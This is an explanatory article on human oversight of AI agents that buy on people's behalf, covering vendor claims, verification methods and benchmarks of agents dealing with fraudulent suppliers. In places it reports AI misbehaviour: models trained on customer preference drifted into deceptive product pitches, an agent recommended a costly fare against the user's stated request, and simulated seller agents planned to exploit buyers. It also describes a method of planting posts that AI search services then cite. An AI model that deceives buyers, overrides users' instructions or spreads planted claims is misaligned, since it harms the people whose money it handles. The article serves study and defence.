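# Human oversight of purchases made by software agents

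## What a buyer hands over to a software agent

In delegated purchasing, a software agent carries out some or all of the steps of a purchase for a buyer. The agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes actions such as searching shops, filling a basket or paying, rather than only giving advice. The buyer is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and whose money it spends. Commitment is the step at which the agent binds the buyer, normally by placing an order or paying. Oversight is anything a person does to follow, check, correct or stop the agent. It is meaningful only if that person has the information, skill, time and power to change the outcome.

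Most agents available to ordinary shoppers still need a person's approval before spending money. In March, the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) described a typical agent as one that searches, compares and starts simple actions once the user confirms them. In October, the e-commerce company Shopify added a checkout that an agent prepares and the buyer approves, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026). In November, an agent in a British trial paid for nine pizzas directly from a bank account, according to TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card*. Shoppers may want to move more slowly than the companies. Sandle's *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (2026) reported European research in which people accepted advice from AI but mostly were not ready to give it control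 of their money.

### Recommending, buying and reordering

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) call a buyer's software agent a proxy consumer and note that it may make recommendations, purchase decisions or both. The difference matters for oversight because a bad recommendation does no harm until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent that buys turns a bad decision directly into an order.

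Some products let an agent place the order but leave the decision to buy with a person. Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* describes one in which a shopper picks an item, including its size and colour, and names a price. When the price falls far enough, Google asks whether to buy, and the shopper confirms the purchase and the shipping details. The agent then places the order on the merchant's site. Google says the purchase does not go through if the final price has risen above the total that the shopper confirmed.

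Automatic purchasing is much older than language models. Companies have long exchanged orders and invoices as standard electronic messages, and AI Engineer's *Agentic commerce* dates the approval of one widely known format, UN/EDIFACT, to 1987. A warehouse system can send such an order whenever stock falls below a set level. Similarly, Amazon's auto-buy feature buys a selected item if it reaches a target price within six months. In both cases a person has already chosen the product and the software waits for a condition to be met, so the person can check the rule once, when writing it. An agent that chooses the product and the supplier may choose differently each time, so checking the instruction is no longer enough to check the purchase.

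The question of how far software may go without a person's approval arose in almost its present form in 1996, when *Kasbah*, by Chavez and Maes, presented a web marketplace from the MIT Media Lab where agents bought and sold for their users. Users gave a buying agent a desired price, a highest acceptable price and a deadline. The agent first offered the desired price, then raised its offer along a chosen curve until it reached the limit on the last day. In one demonstration, a selling agent asked 100 for an ace of spades, with a floor of 50, while a buying agent opened at 70 with a ceiling of 110. They agreed on 79 after about a minute and a half. Users could require the agent to get their approval before finalising a deal, and people handled the physical exchange themselves.

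Test users of the Kasbah prototype disliked seeing their agents do things no person would do, such as taking the first acceptable offer when a better one was available. Early testers also seemed uneasy about handing a purchase to software whose behaviour was hard to predict, particularly if it had the authority to complete the transaction, so the designers simplified the agents. In October 1996, 171 symposium guests used the simplified version in a trial that Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues describe in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*. The agents' deals were binding. In six hours the guests created 625 agents, 510 of which made deals, and some guests bought more than they could pay for. They were using play money, so the trial is weak evidence of how careful people are with their own money. Kasbah's users set their limits in numbers and could read every offer their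 agent had made, whereas a modern agent accepts a much vaguer request and weighs many things besides price.

### A purchase, step by step

In *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, Guttman, Moukas and Maes divided consumer buying into six stages, from noticing a need to judging the purchase afterwards. They thought software agents were best suited to the middle stages of finding products, comparing merchants and negotiating. Language models have widened that range, and *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes the whole buying process as increasingly moving inside a model that sits between consumer and seller. A finer division into nine steps is more useful for oversight, because the buyer loses sight of something different at each step.

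The buyer first types a request, which the agent turns into criteria. No request covers everything, and Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to writing a complete contract, which is also generally impossible. Someone shopping for a quiet fan in person would soon find out how much noise they can tolerate and how much they would pay to avoid it. When an agent does the shopping, it makes that trade-off, and the buyer may never learn about it.

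The agent then searches for the product, but only in the shops it can enter. BargainFinder, a price-comparison program that Andersen Consulting launched in 1995, queried nine online CD shops, and a third of those it accessed blocked it, partly because they did not want to compete on price alone. Retailers are again divided over whether to admit agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Amazon blocks outside agents as it builds its own. It also reports that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases in the United States closed on Amazon's own website, so an agent shut out of Amazon misses a large part of the market. The "best price" such an agent finds is the best among the shops that let it in, and the buyer does not see which shops are missing.

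To make a shortlist, the agent discards nearly everything it found, including offers that a person scrolling through the results would at least have glimpsed. Commercial arrangements can also affect the shortlist. AI Engineer recounts that when OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchant fees did not affect which products appeared, but that having the checkout enabled could affect the ranking of merchants selling a chosen product. The agent then checks the offers, which can mean anything from comparing a certificate with the issuer's register to repeating the product page. The buyer usually sees the conclusion but not how thoroughly the agent checked. If the agent then negotiates, the buyer sees the agreed price and perhaps none of the offers that either side refused.

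Committing to a purchase and paying for it are separate events, even when a single click appears to do both. A merchant may accept an order whose payment later fails, or take a payment and then fail to supply the goods. When an agent handles both steps, the buyer does not go through the merchant's checkout page, where delivery charges and return terms often appear. Payment and technology companies have begun to write protocols that record what the buyer authorised at this stage.

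After an agent makes a purchase, people mostly receive the goods and handle any disputes themselves. Google tells buyers to contact the merchant about a wrong item, a return or a late parcel. The buyer may be dealing for the first time with a merchant the software chose.

### Two gaps in information

Throughout these steps, the vendor has more information about the goods than the agent has, and the agent has more information about its own search than the buyer has.

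Like any buyer at a distance, a software agent knows less about the product than the vendor does. The vendor can examine the stock, and knows which batch failed inspection and whether the van will really leave on Tuesday. The agent has only text and pictures, many of them from the vendor. Economists commonly worry that if buyers in such markets cannot tell good products from bad, they will not pay extra for good ones, and honest sellers of better products will lose out. A person shopping online is hardly better placed, since they cannot pick up the product either, and an agent can at least read more documents than a person would.

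Delegating a purchase creates an information gap between the buyer and the agent. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that the buyer does not know before the task what the agent is good at, and cannot easily tell afterwards whether it did the job well. Under US common law, a human representative must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the client would want. Kolt thinks this duty is hard to extend to software because nobody can yet say reliably what an AI agent "knows", or whether it reports that accurately.

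How much does a buyer lose by seeing only the winning option? Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, worked out a bound, with firms and regulators in mind. Put in terms of shopping, the agent looks at n offers. Offer i is worth xᵢ to the buyer, while the agent ranks offers by some other quantity yᵢ, which might reflect a commission or merely a quirk of training. Left alone, the agent proposes the offer with the highest y, and the buyer gets whatever x comes with it. Now let the buyer announce a threshold θ and refuse anything worth less. There is always a threshold at which

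E[value of the accepted offer] ≥ ½ · E[max(x₁, …, xₙ)],

so the buyer can expect at least half of what a personal search through n offers would have brought, however badly the agent's ranking fits the buyer's interests. The reason is fairly simple. Set θ so that there is an even chance of at least one offer reaching it. Half the time, then, the buyer gets at least θ. And whenever one offer reaches θ, there is at least an even chance that no other does, which leaves the agent nothing else to propose and gives the buyer the whole excess over θ. Together these two amounts come to at least half the expected value of the best offer. If x and y are statistically independent, with no ties to complicate matters, the guarantee rises to about 63%.

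The proof has two conditions that bear on purchasing. The buyer must know n, and Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing how hard the agent searched may matter more than knowing what the agent stands to gain. The buyer must also be able to judge the value of the offer. The gap between vendor and agent prevents this for many goods, since a threshold on quality does not help a buyer who cannot observe quality. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) starts from an assumption closer to online buying, that the agent can see the value of every option and the buyer cannot see the value of any.

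Experiments suggest that the mismatch between x and y occurs even when nobody has bribed the agent. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same requests and the same pool of 200 flights, insurance plans or graduate programmes, varying only the personal data of 32 invented users. Over about 325,000 runs, eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The largest average difference on flights was $198, with Claude Opus 4.8. Priyanshu and colleagues concede that a more expensive recommendation can sometimes suit a wealthier user. But in one run, the user asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago, and the agent, after reading three emails about the user's finances, recommended a $601 business-class ticket. The pool included a $91 ticket, which a user shown only the recommendation would have had no way of knowing about.

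### An example: gloves for a clinic

Suppose a clinic tells its agent to buy 200 boxes of examination gloves that meet a stated standard, for no more than $1,600 including delivery, to arrive within ten days. The agent chooses a vendor and shows the clinic's manager an approval screen. Each line on that screen relies on a vendor claim, which is any statement by the vendor that is relevant to the purchase.

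| What the vendor says | What the manager sees | What the manager cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The gloves meet the standard; certificate attached | "Meets standard: yes" | Whether the certificate is genuine, current and for this product |
| $7.20 a box, delivery included | Total: $1,440 | Whether a cheaper suitable offer existed |
| In stock | "Available" | Whether the vendor is holding 200 boxes for the clinic |
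| Ships within six days | "Arrives in six days" | That the agent has taken a dispatch time for an arrival time |
| Authorised distributor | The vendor's name | Whether the manufacturer would confirm it |
| Unopened boxes returnable for 30 days | Nothing | That the return terms exist at all |

The delivery address, the payment method and a button marked "Approve" appear below these lines. Everything on the screen falls within the instruction. The manager can catch a wrong address or an odd total, and can compare the order with the last one. But to judge whether the gloves meet the standard, which matters most to patients, the manager has only one word from the agent, and the agent may have taken it from the vendor.

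### Consumer and business purchases

Somebody buying a single box of the same gloves for home would risk a few dollars and decide alone. Business purchases tend to be larger, to recur and to involve several people. At the clinic, a nurse reports the need, the manager approves the order and a bookkeeper pays the invoice. Organisations also have purchasing rules, such as lists of approved suppliers, spending limits and, for bigger orders, a requirement to get quotations from several vendors. They have long experience of delegation, too. *Delegated Contracting* (2025) models a company that leaves purchasing to a regional office, which understands the need better than headquarters does but may spend too freely. A company that brings in an agent already has a system for handling this problem, but a household usually doesn't.

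Consumers have more legal protection. In the United States, a consumer who properly notifies the bank usually loses at most $50 to unauthorised payments on a credit card and $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*. Those limits may not help someone whose agent had permission to buy but bought the wrong thing. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority says consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes the decision. A clinic with 200 boxes of unsuitable gloves would generally have to rely first on its contract with the vendor, including the return terms its manager never saw.

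## How different vendor claims can be verified

On the clinic manager's approval screen, "Meets standard: yes" and "Total: $1,440" looked equally reliable. The agent can confirm the total in seconds, but the clinic could use all the gloves without learning whether they met the standard. Verification means testing a vendor's claim against evidence that the vendor does not control or that would be hard to fake, and what counts as good evidence depends on the claim.

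### Search, experience and credence claims

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search qualities, which buyers can judge by inspection before they pay, from experience qualities, which they discover only afterwards. His *Advertising as Information* (1974) gives the style of a dress as an example of a search quality and the taste of canned tuna as an example of an experience quality. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. Whether tuna was caught without harming dolphins is a credence quality, because a buyer can't tell by eating it.

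*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that economists use "credence good" in two slightly different senses. Sometimes buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it, as with the tuna. In other cases they can see the result but don't know what they needed, like a driver whose car runs again after the mechanic has replaced five parts. The clinic could have both problems. It cannot see whether the gloves meet the standard, and if it asked the vendor which grade to buy, it could not easily tell whether the vendor had recommended more protection than the work requires.

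Most products have qualities of all three kinds, so it makes more sense to sort the vendor's claims than the gloves.

| Vendor claim | Kind of claim | How the clinic can check it |
|---|---|---|
| $7.20 a box, delivery included | Search | Read the written offer and the basket total |
| Unopened boxes returnable for 30 days | Search for the wording, experience for whether the vendor honours it | Read the terms; later, try to return a box |
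| In stock | Experience | See whether 200 boxes arrive |
| Ships within six days | Experience | Compare the promised and actual dispatch dates |
| Authorised distributor | Credence | Ask the manufacturer |
| Meets the standard | Credence | Ask the certificate's issuer, or a laboratory |

A credence claim can be easy to verify. The clinic could never tell from the gloves whether the vendor is an authorised distributor, but it could find out with one email to the manufacturer. Delegating the purchase can also turn a search quality into an experience quality. An agent cannot stretch a glove to see how thick it is, as a shopper in a store could, so the clinic learns the thickness from use.

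Nelson thought buyers could trust claims about search qualities more, because a customer who spots a lie before paying won't buy. Some exaggeration still works, since a customer who has already travelled to the shop may buy anyway. With experience qualities, customers' main power is to stop buying from the seller. That keeps a manufacturer from selling a foot balm as a stomach remedy, but not from claiming that its stomach remedy is the most soothing. Even this power is weak with credence qualities, because a cheated customer may still be satisfied.

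### When a model writes the sales pitch

Nelson's argument assumes a seller who calculates whether a lie would be profitable. A language model that writes sales pitches may begin to misrepresent products without anyone deciding that it should. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to sell electronics. The models wrote competing pitches from real Amazon product descriptions, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. Each model then trained on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what customers would say about the pitches. Afterwards, another model, GPT-4o, compared pitches for new products with those products' descriptions and flagged misrepresentations.

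Misrepresentation rose for both Llama and Qwen under both training methods, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Llama's rate rose from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41% with the simpler training and 2.60% with training that used customers' comments. Qwen's rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% and 1.27%, respectively. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

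These numbers are small, and the paper's abstract makes them look more dramatic by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different versions of the training. The gain in persuasiveness seems real, at least for Llama, where people preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But Qwen hardly sold any better after training and still misrepresented more, so it isn't clear that the false statements won customers. A buyer's agent could catch a made-up claim like the silicone one by comparing the pitch with the manufacturer's specification, unless the same model wrote both.

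### Prices, and where they come from

Agents often fail to get a price from the vendor, even though price should be the easiest claim to verify. PPC Land's *AI agents can't read pricing on a third of top B2B sites* describes a June 2026 test by David Kaufman, founder of Siteline, in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up the prices and features of 100 business software products. The agent met at least one access error in 30% of its 534 sessions. In those sessions it took 58% of its content from third parties, compared with 12% in sessions without errors.

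The customer-support company Zendesk, for instance, displayed its prices in a table that needed JavaScript, so the agent found no prices when it loaded the page. After another page also failed, the agent took Zendesk's prices from two blogs owned by companies that sell competing support software.

Agents cite third parties for prices less often when the vendor publishes a price, but some still do. *Where AI agents get stuck on your site* (Indig, 2026) describes a further test of 100 products, conducted with Kaufman, in which each task was run five times. When the vendor published no price, 45% of the pricing runs cited at least one third party. When the vendor did publish one, 18% still did. In most of the remaining runs without a public price, the agent correctly reported that the vendor did not give one or wanted buyers to contact its sales team. Giving a price anyway can be useless to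 the buyer. The newsletter Growth Unhinged describes AI answers that put one unnamed company's software at anywhere from about $100 to $2,400 per user per month, when the company has no public pricing page.

A price quoted by a third party does not bind the vendor. An agent can use it to decide whether a vendor is worth approaching, but before it commits to a purchase it needs a written quotation or a basket total from the vendor, with delivery, tax and any minimum order included.

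Several pages giving the same figure may look like confirmation even when they all copied it from one source. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, audited 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao, that had already passed a correctness test. In 85 answers (33.2%), the assistant cited several pages that did not trace back to at least two independent sources. In another 32, it ignored a disagreement among the pages it had retrieved. The audit did not focus on shopping, where the problem may well be worse because so many retailers copy the manufacturer's description.

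An agent that searched for research on software prices, for example, could cite three publications without having found three independent studies. Kaufman took part in both tests, and *AI agents can't read your pricing*, an article by Singer and Caplow for the research company Forrester, repeats the results of the June test.

Copying is usually innocent, but anyone can also plant a claim. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, made up a concept that had never appeared on the web and posted about it on public sites from ordinary accounts. Within seven days, eight of the ten AI search services they tested had cited the posts. This was easier than changing what the services report about a well-known product, because no other pages covered the concept. A new brand of gloves from an obscure vendor is closer to the made-up concept, since few other pages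 would cover it.

To count independent sources, an agent has to trace each page back to whoever first published the fact, using links, dates and shared wording. Models can learn to do this better. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to write answers from documents already retrieved by a search, rewarding it for how well it used its sources. The share of answers supported by at least two independent origins rose from 31.4% to 61.7%, as judged by a different model. But some claims have only one origin. Only the vendor knows how much stock it has, so an agent that reports an item as "in stock" should add that the vendor is the only source.

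### Certificates and digital signatures

To check the certificate for the clinic's gloves, the agent notes its number, issuer, holder, product, standard and expiry date. It finds the issuer's public register through its own search, because a link on a forged certificate may lead to a forged register. It looks up the number and compares every detail of the register entry with the vendor's copy and the gloves on offer. It should also check whether a recognised accreditation body has approved the issuer to certify gloves, since anybody can set up a company that issues certificates.

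If everything matches, the agent has confirmed that the issuer certified this product for this company and has not withdrawn the certificate, but not that the clinic will receive this product. A dishonest vendor can attach a manufacturer's genuine certificate to an offer of somebody else's gloves. The issuer may also have tested a few samples three years ago and none from the current batch. Some issuers have no public register, so the agent has to write to them and wait for a reply.

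Digital signatures can automate part of checking a vendor's certificate. The issuer publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret, which it uses to compute a signature from the exact text of the certificate. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this text, and the check fails if even one digit of the expiry date has been changed. The agent still needs to get the public key from somewhere other than the vendor and check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It must also confirm that the vendor is the company named in the certificate, since signed files are easy to copy. If the certificate includes that company's own public key, the agent can ask the vendor to sign a random number, which a company that only copied the file can't do because it lacks the matching secret key.

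A valid signature shows whose key was used to sign a claim, but not whether the claim is true. An inspector who never opened the box can sign a valid certificate, and so can a thief who has stolen the inspector's key. If the vendor signs its own statement that the gloves meet the standard, the clinic learns nothing new about the gloves, but the vendor will find it harder to deny the statement later. A buyer's signature can similarly record what the buyer authorised.

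### When a check is worth its cost

Every check takes time or money, so an agent needs some way to decide which ones to make. Suppose that checking a certificate costs $40 and catches 90% of false ones. Suppose also that 5% of certificates are false, and that accepting a false one costs the clinic $10,000 in replacement gloves, staff time and possible harm to patients. These numbers are invented, but they show how the sum works. The expected saving is

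0.05 × 0.90 × $10,000 = $450.

After paying for the check, the clinic is $410 better off on average. The check would still pay for itself if only one certificate in 225 were false.

A second check adds far less. If it costs another $40 and catches 90% of the false certificates that slipped past the first, it saves

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.90 × $10,000 = $45,

which barely covers its cost. Even that assumes the two checks fail for different reasons. If both rely on the same register, a forgery that gets past one will get past the other, and the second $40 buys nothing.

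The result depends heavily on how much a mistake would cost. For someone buying a single box for home, who might lose $20, the first check would save 90 cents on average. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, where an agent wrongly rejects an honest vendor, which delays the order and may push the buyer towards a more expensive supplier. The share of false claims is the hardest number to find. Nobody knows it for most products, although researchers have begun to measure how much agents lose to fraud.

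### Tests, samples and references

A laboratory can look for holes in the gloves by filling them with water, which answers a question that no document can. It needs gloves from the batch that the clinic will actually receive, chosen by the laboratory or the buyer. A vendor asked for a sample will naturally send a good one. The test also destroys the gloves, so it can cover only a few of them. If a share d of the gloves is defective, the chance that a random sample of n contains no defective glove at all is

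(1 − d)ⁿ.

If 2% of the gloves are defective, a sample of 50 will contain no defective ones about 36% of the time. The laboratory would need to test 149 gloves for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If an agent reports "sample passed" without the sample size, the person reviewing the purchase can't tell how strong the evidence is.

References are better suited to experience claims. A dental practice that has ordered from the vendor for two years knows whether its parcels arrive on time and whether the vendor answers the telephone when one is late. The agent should confirm that the practice exists and really bought from the vendor, then ask about specific problems such as late deliveries and refused returns. If the vendor chose the references, they are probably its happiest customers, so it helps to find a few customers independently. References are nearly worthless for credence claims,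 however many there are, because the dental practice can't see whether its gloves meet the standard either.

### Matching the order, the delivery and the invoice

The remaining experience claims can be checked when the goods arrive. Companies use a routine often called three-way matching, in which they compare the order, a record of what arrived and the vendor's invoice line by line before paying. Suppose the clinic ordered 200 boxes at $7.20 each, someone at the clinic counted 180 on arrival, and the invoice is for 200. The software finds that the order and invoice match but the delivery is 20 boxes short. It approves 180 × $7.20 = $1,296, withholds $144 and asks the vendor about the missing boxes.

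Matching shows that the vendor is charging the agreed price for the quantity received. It catches short deliveries, duplicate invoices and price increases since the order. It doesn't verify what is inside the boxes unless someone opens them. It can also fail without anyone noticing if all three records come from the vendor. If an agent enters "200 received" because the vendor sent an email saying "delivered", the match only compares the vendor's claims with each other, so the count needs to come from whoever unpacked the boxes. If the agent paid by card when it placed the order, as consumers' agents usually do, the clinic can't withhold payment and has to ask for a refund.

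### Escrow and warranties

A buyer who does not yet trust a vendor can use escrow. The buyer pays a third party, the vendor sends the goods, and the third party releases the money when the buyer accepts them or a deadline passes. Escrow does not directly verify the vendor's claims, but a vendor with no goods to send has little reason to agree to it. It works well for claims that the buyer can check before the deadline, such as quantity, size and arrival date, but offers little protection against a defect that appears three months later. Fraudsters also set up fake escrow services, so an agent should not accept a service proposed by an unfamiliar vendor without checking it.

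With a warranty, the vendor promises to pay if a claim turns out to be false. This costs an honest vendor little and a dishonest one a lot, so the offer of a warranty is itself some evidence for the claim. How strong that evidence is depends on whether buyers actually use their warranties. Suppose a seller gains $800 by lying about an order and would owe a $4,000 penalty if a buyer challenged the lie successfully. If 90% of challenges to false claims succeed and buyers challenge a share q of the sales, lying stops paying only when

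q × 0.90 × $4,000 > $800,

which means that q must exceed about 22%. If only half of the challenges succeeded, buyers would have to challenge 40% of sales. If buyers challenged just one sale in ten, the penalty would have to be almost $8,900. A warranty that looks generous may therefore deter nobody if claiming on it takes an afternoon of paperwork. An agent that could file the claim in a minute would make the same warranty more of a threat.

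*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested such warranties in a simulated market. GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. Sellers could advertise either kind as the other, and buyers found out the true quality only after paying. A seller therefore earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality.

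In one version of the market, buyers could rely only on sellers' past ratings. In the other, sellers could also attach a warranty to a product, backed by a deposit of $8 if they advertised it as high-quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and receive the deposit if it was false, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. By the same calculation as above, lying about a product under warranty earns less than honesty once buyers challenge more than 25% of false claims. Lei and colleagues ran each version five times.

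| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Low-quality products sold as high-quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

False sales fell from about 13% of the total to 3%, and both sides ended up better off. When Lei and colleagues asked the sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans, all of them intended to exploit the final rounds, when bad ratings would no longer matter, and about 63% planned to return under a new identity. Human sellers behave similarly. Lei and colleagues cite eBay research in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

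The comparison with warranties is not quite fair to ratings. Buyers in the simulation had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so even a seller with terrible ratings sold out every round. In theory, purely self-interested sellers in that market would have lied about everything. The simulated sellers were far more honest, and the payoffs do not explain why. The warranties were also tested under ideal conditions, since every challenge to a false claim succeeded.

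Warranties worked less well in a price war. Lei and colleagues repeated the experiment while telling sellers that they faced higher platform fees, a debt crisis or aggressive price competition. Under the first two pressures, warranties kept false sales at or near zero. In the price war, false sales averaged 8.0 per run with warranties and 9.8 without, too close to tell apart in five runs. Sellers could also exchange messages in all of these runs. Even in the ratings-only market, false sales stayed below ten per run, fewer than with warranties in the original experiment. Something other than the warranty, possibly the messages, evidently had a large effect on the sellers' honesty.

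An experiment with people gives firmer support for making sellers pay for false claims. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 participants trade a credence good, where sellers knew what each buyer needed but buyers did not. They varied whether sellers had to provide sufficient quality (liability), whether they had to charge for what they had provided, whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and whether sellers competed. Liability made by far the most difference, while letting buyers recognise sellers made little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still frequently provided insufficient quality.

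Liability in that experiment was perfect because sellers subject to it could not provide too little. A real warranty depends on the buyer noticing that something is wrong. Even with a warranty that its gloves met the standard, the clinic would have to send some to a laboratory to find out whether it had a claim.

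## How reliably agents judge vendors

Every check described so far helps only if the agent makes it and reads the result correctly. An agent judging the clinic's glove vendors could fail in three ways. It could believe a false claim, for example because a trade website repeats it. It could skip an available check, such as looking up the certificate in the issuer's register. Or it could pick a vendor for an irrelevant reason, such as the vendor's place in a list. These failures need different remedies, because a rule that forces the agent to consult the register won't stop it from favouring whichever vendor comes first.

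### A simulated year of dealing with suppliers

The most detailed evidence comes from a simulation built mainly by researchers at the Chinese retail company Alibaba. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 and a simulated year to run an online retail business. The agent finds suppliers, bargains with them by message, pays in full when a deal closes and resells the goods through up to four shops. The agent is warned in its instructions that not all suppliers are honest. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent, each running one of five scams.

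| Scam | Suppliers | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|
| Membership fee | 31 | Charges ¥1,000 for member prices that never arrive |
| Promised discount | 31 | Overcharges now and promises a cheap next order, which never comes |
| False urgency | 30 | Invents deadlines and rival buyers so that the agent won't haggle |
| Short delivery | 30 | Takes payment for the full order and sends 60% to 70% of it |
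| Defective goods | 30 | Sends stock that customers return at least 40% of the time |

Some dishonest suppliers use membership fees, promised discounts or false urgency before the deal. The lowest price they will accept is on average about 22% above an honest supplier's minimum, but an honest supplier might also quote that price. Suppliers that deliver too little or send defective goods quote prices similar to an honest supplier's and write ordinary messages, so the agent can detect them only by checking what arrives.

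An agent can detect an inflated price by haggling. With each counter-offer, suppliers running the pre-deal scams lowered their prices by 0.79% to 1.66% of the product's market price, while honest suppliers lowered theirs by 3.94% to 9.93%. An agent that accepts an early quote misses this difference. Haggling does not help against suppliers that cheat at delivery, because they lowered their prices by about 4.4%, which is within the honest range.

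Fixed rules set every supplier's prices and decisions, and a separate language model only puts them into words. An agent therefore cannot persuade a supplier to sell below its minimum price, and every model faces the same market.

### How much money reached fraudulent suppliers

Fan and colleagues tested 18 models, counting one twice because it ran at two reasoning levels. Each ran the simulated year five times. All 18 sent some money to fraudulent suppliers, and the table shows seven of the models.

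| Model | Share of order spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Average amount per run | Average final assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.12% | ¥400 | ¥259,000 |
| Fable 5 | 3.46% | ¥49,700 | ¥805,000 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 6.13% | ¥57,800 | ¥416,000 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 9.85% | ¥67,400 | ¥165,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.59% | ¥535,600 | ¥702,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.48% | ¥689,100 | ¥1,431,000 |
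| Qwen3.5-Plus | 20.11% | ¥13,100 | ¥1,100 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made by far the most money but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at avoiding them and ranked eighth in final assets. The percentages overstate what the fraud cost because they include payments for goods that arrived and sold.

Fraudulent suppliers make up 26.4% of the list, so a buyer that chose suppliers at random and spent the same amount with each would send about 26% of its money to fraudulent ones. Fan and colleagues report that every model's spending showed some screening of suppliers. Compared with the random buyer, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided less than a third of the fraudulent spending, while Fable 5 avoided almost nine-tenths.

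Every model sent fraudulent suppliers roughly their share of first messages, but the models differed in how often they went on to order. Claude Opus 4.7 bought from 4.0% of the fraudulent suppliers it contacted and GPT-5.6 Sol from 31.7%. Some of this difference may not reflect judgement, because the simulation does not record why an agent dropped a supplier. An agent that recognised a scam looks the same in the results as one that simply stopped writing.

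Five runs are also very few for a measure that varies this much. For 15 of the 18 models, the share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers had a standard deviation across runs larger than the share itself. Claude Opus 4.7's figure of 0.12% rests on a single fraudulent order in five simulated years, and a second could have doubled it. GLM 5.2, the one model tested twice, sent 1.99% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers at its "high" reasoning setting and 19.68% at "max". Anyone who tested only one setting would have formed a very different opinion of the model depending on which they chose, but it would be rash to conclude that the extra reasoning caused the increase.

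Alibaba's Qwen team entered four of its own models in a test that it had helped to design. The newest, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, finished with more money than any other model whose weights are public. The team's results on fraud were weaker, with that model seventh and Qwen3.5-Plus last. The simulation also accidentally includes a clue to which suppliers are honest. Suppliers' email addresses end in a number, and within each product category the honest suppliers have the lower numbers. Agents contacted fraudulent suppliers about as often as chance would predict, so they do not seem to have used the clue to decide whom to approach.

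### Checks that agents did not make, or made too early

In one run, GPT-5.5 ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen at ¥112 each from the supplier Vertex Supply. Six days later, it received a notice that 103 packs had arrived. It had paid ¥16,800, including ¥5,264 for the 47 packs that never came. The agent had access to both the ordered and delivered quantities, but no message showed them together, and it never compared its deliveries with its orders. It placed 17 orders with short-delivery suppliers in that simulated year.

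Three-way matching would have caught the shortfall, and ordinary software can do it even if the agent doesn't request it. The agent had already paid, but the mismatch would have given it a good reason not to order from Vertex Supply again.

In the same run, the agent did make one check, but too soon. It had bought 12 smartphones at ¥720 each from a supplier called Crystal Direct. Before ordering more, it looked up the phones' return record and found that four had been sold and none returned. It praised this record in a message to the supplier and offered ¥740 each for 20 more. But returns in the simulation take three to seven days to arrive, and the four customers had not had time to send anything back. Ten days later, half the phones sold from the original batch were being returned. An agent that reports "no returns" should also say how many units have been with customers long enough to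 be returned.

Most deals with fraudulent suppliers were part of a repeat relationship. Of 1,141 such agreements, 943 were for a product that the agent agreed to buy from the same supplier at least twice in that run. Agents did not become more careful with experience. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers accounted for a larger share of concluded negotiations late in the year than early on.

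Forgetting may explain part of this. When an agent's record of its conversations and actions grew too long, the simulation deleted the oldest parts. Agents could save up to 20 notes that survived these deletions, but only 2.1% of their actions involved notes, and Qwen3.5-Plus never wrote one. A company that keeps a supplier's delivery and return history in its own database does not have to rely on the agent's memory.

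### Why profit is a poor test of screening

A retailer can lose money to fraudulent suppliers and still do well. It may still make a profit on goods bought at an inflated price, and if a supplier delivers only two-thirds of an order, it can sell what arrives. GPT-5.6 Sol sold so much that its mistakes with suppliers hardly showed in its final balance.

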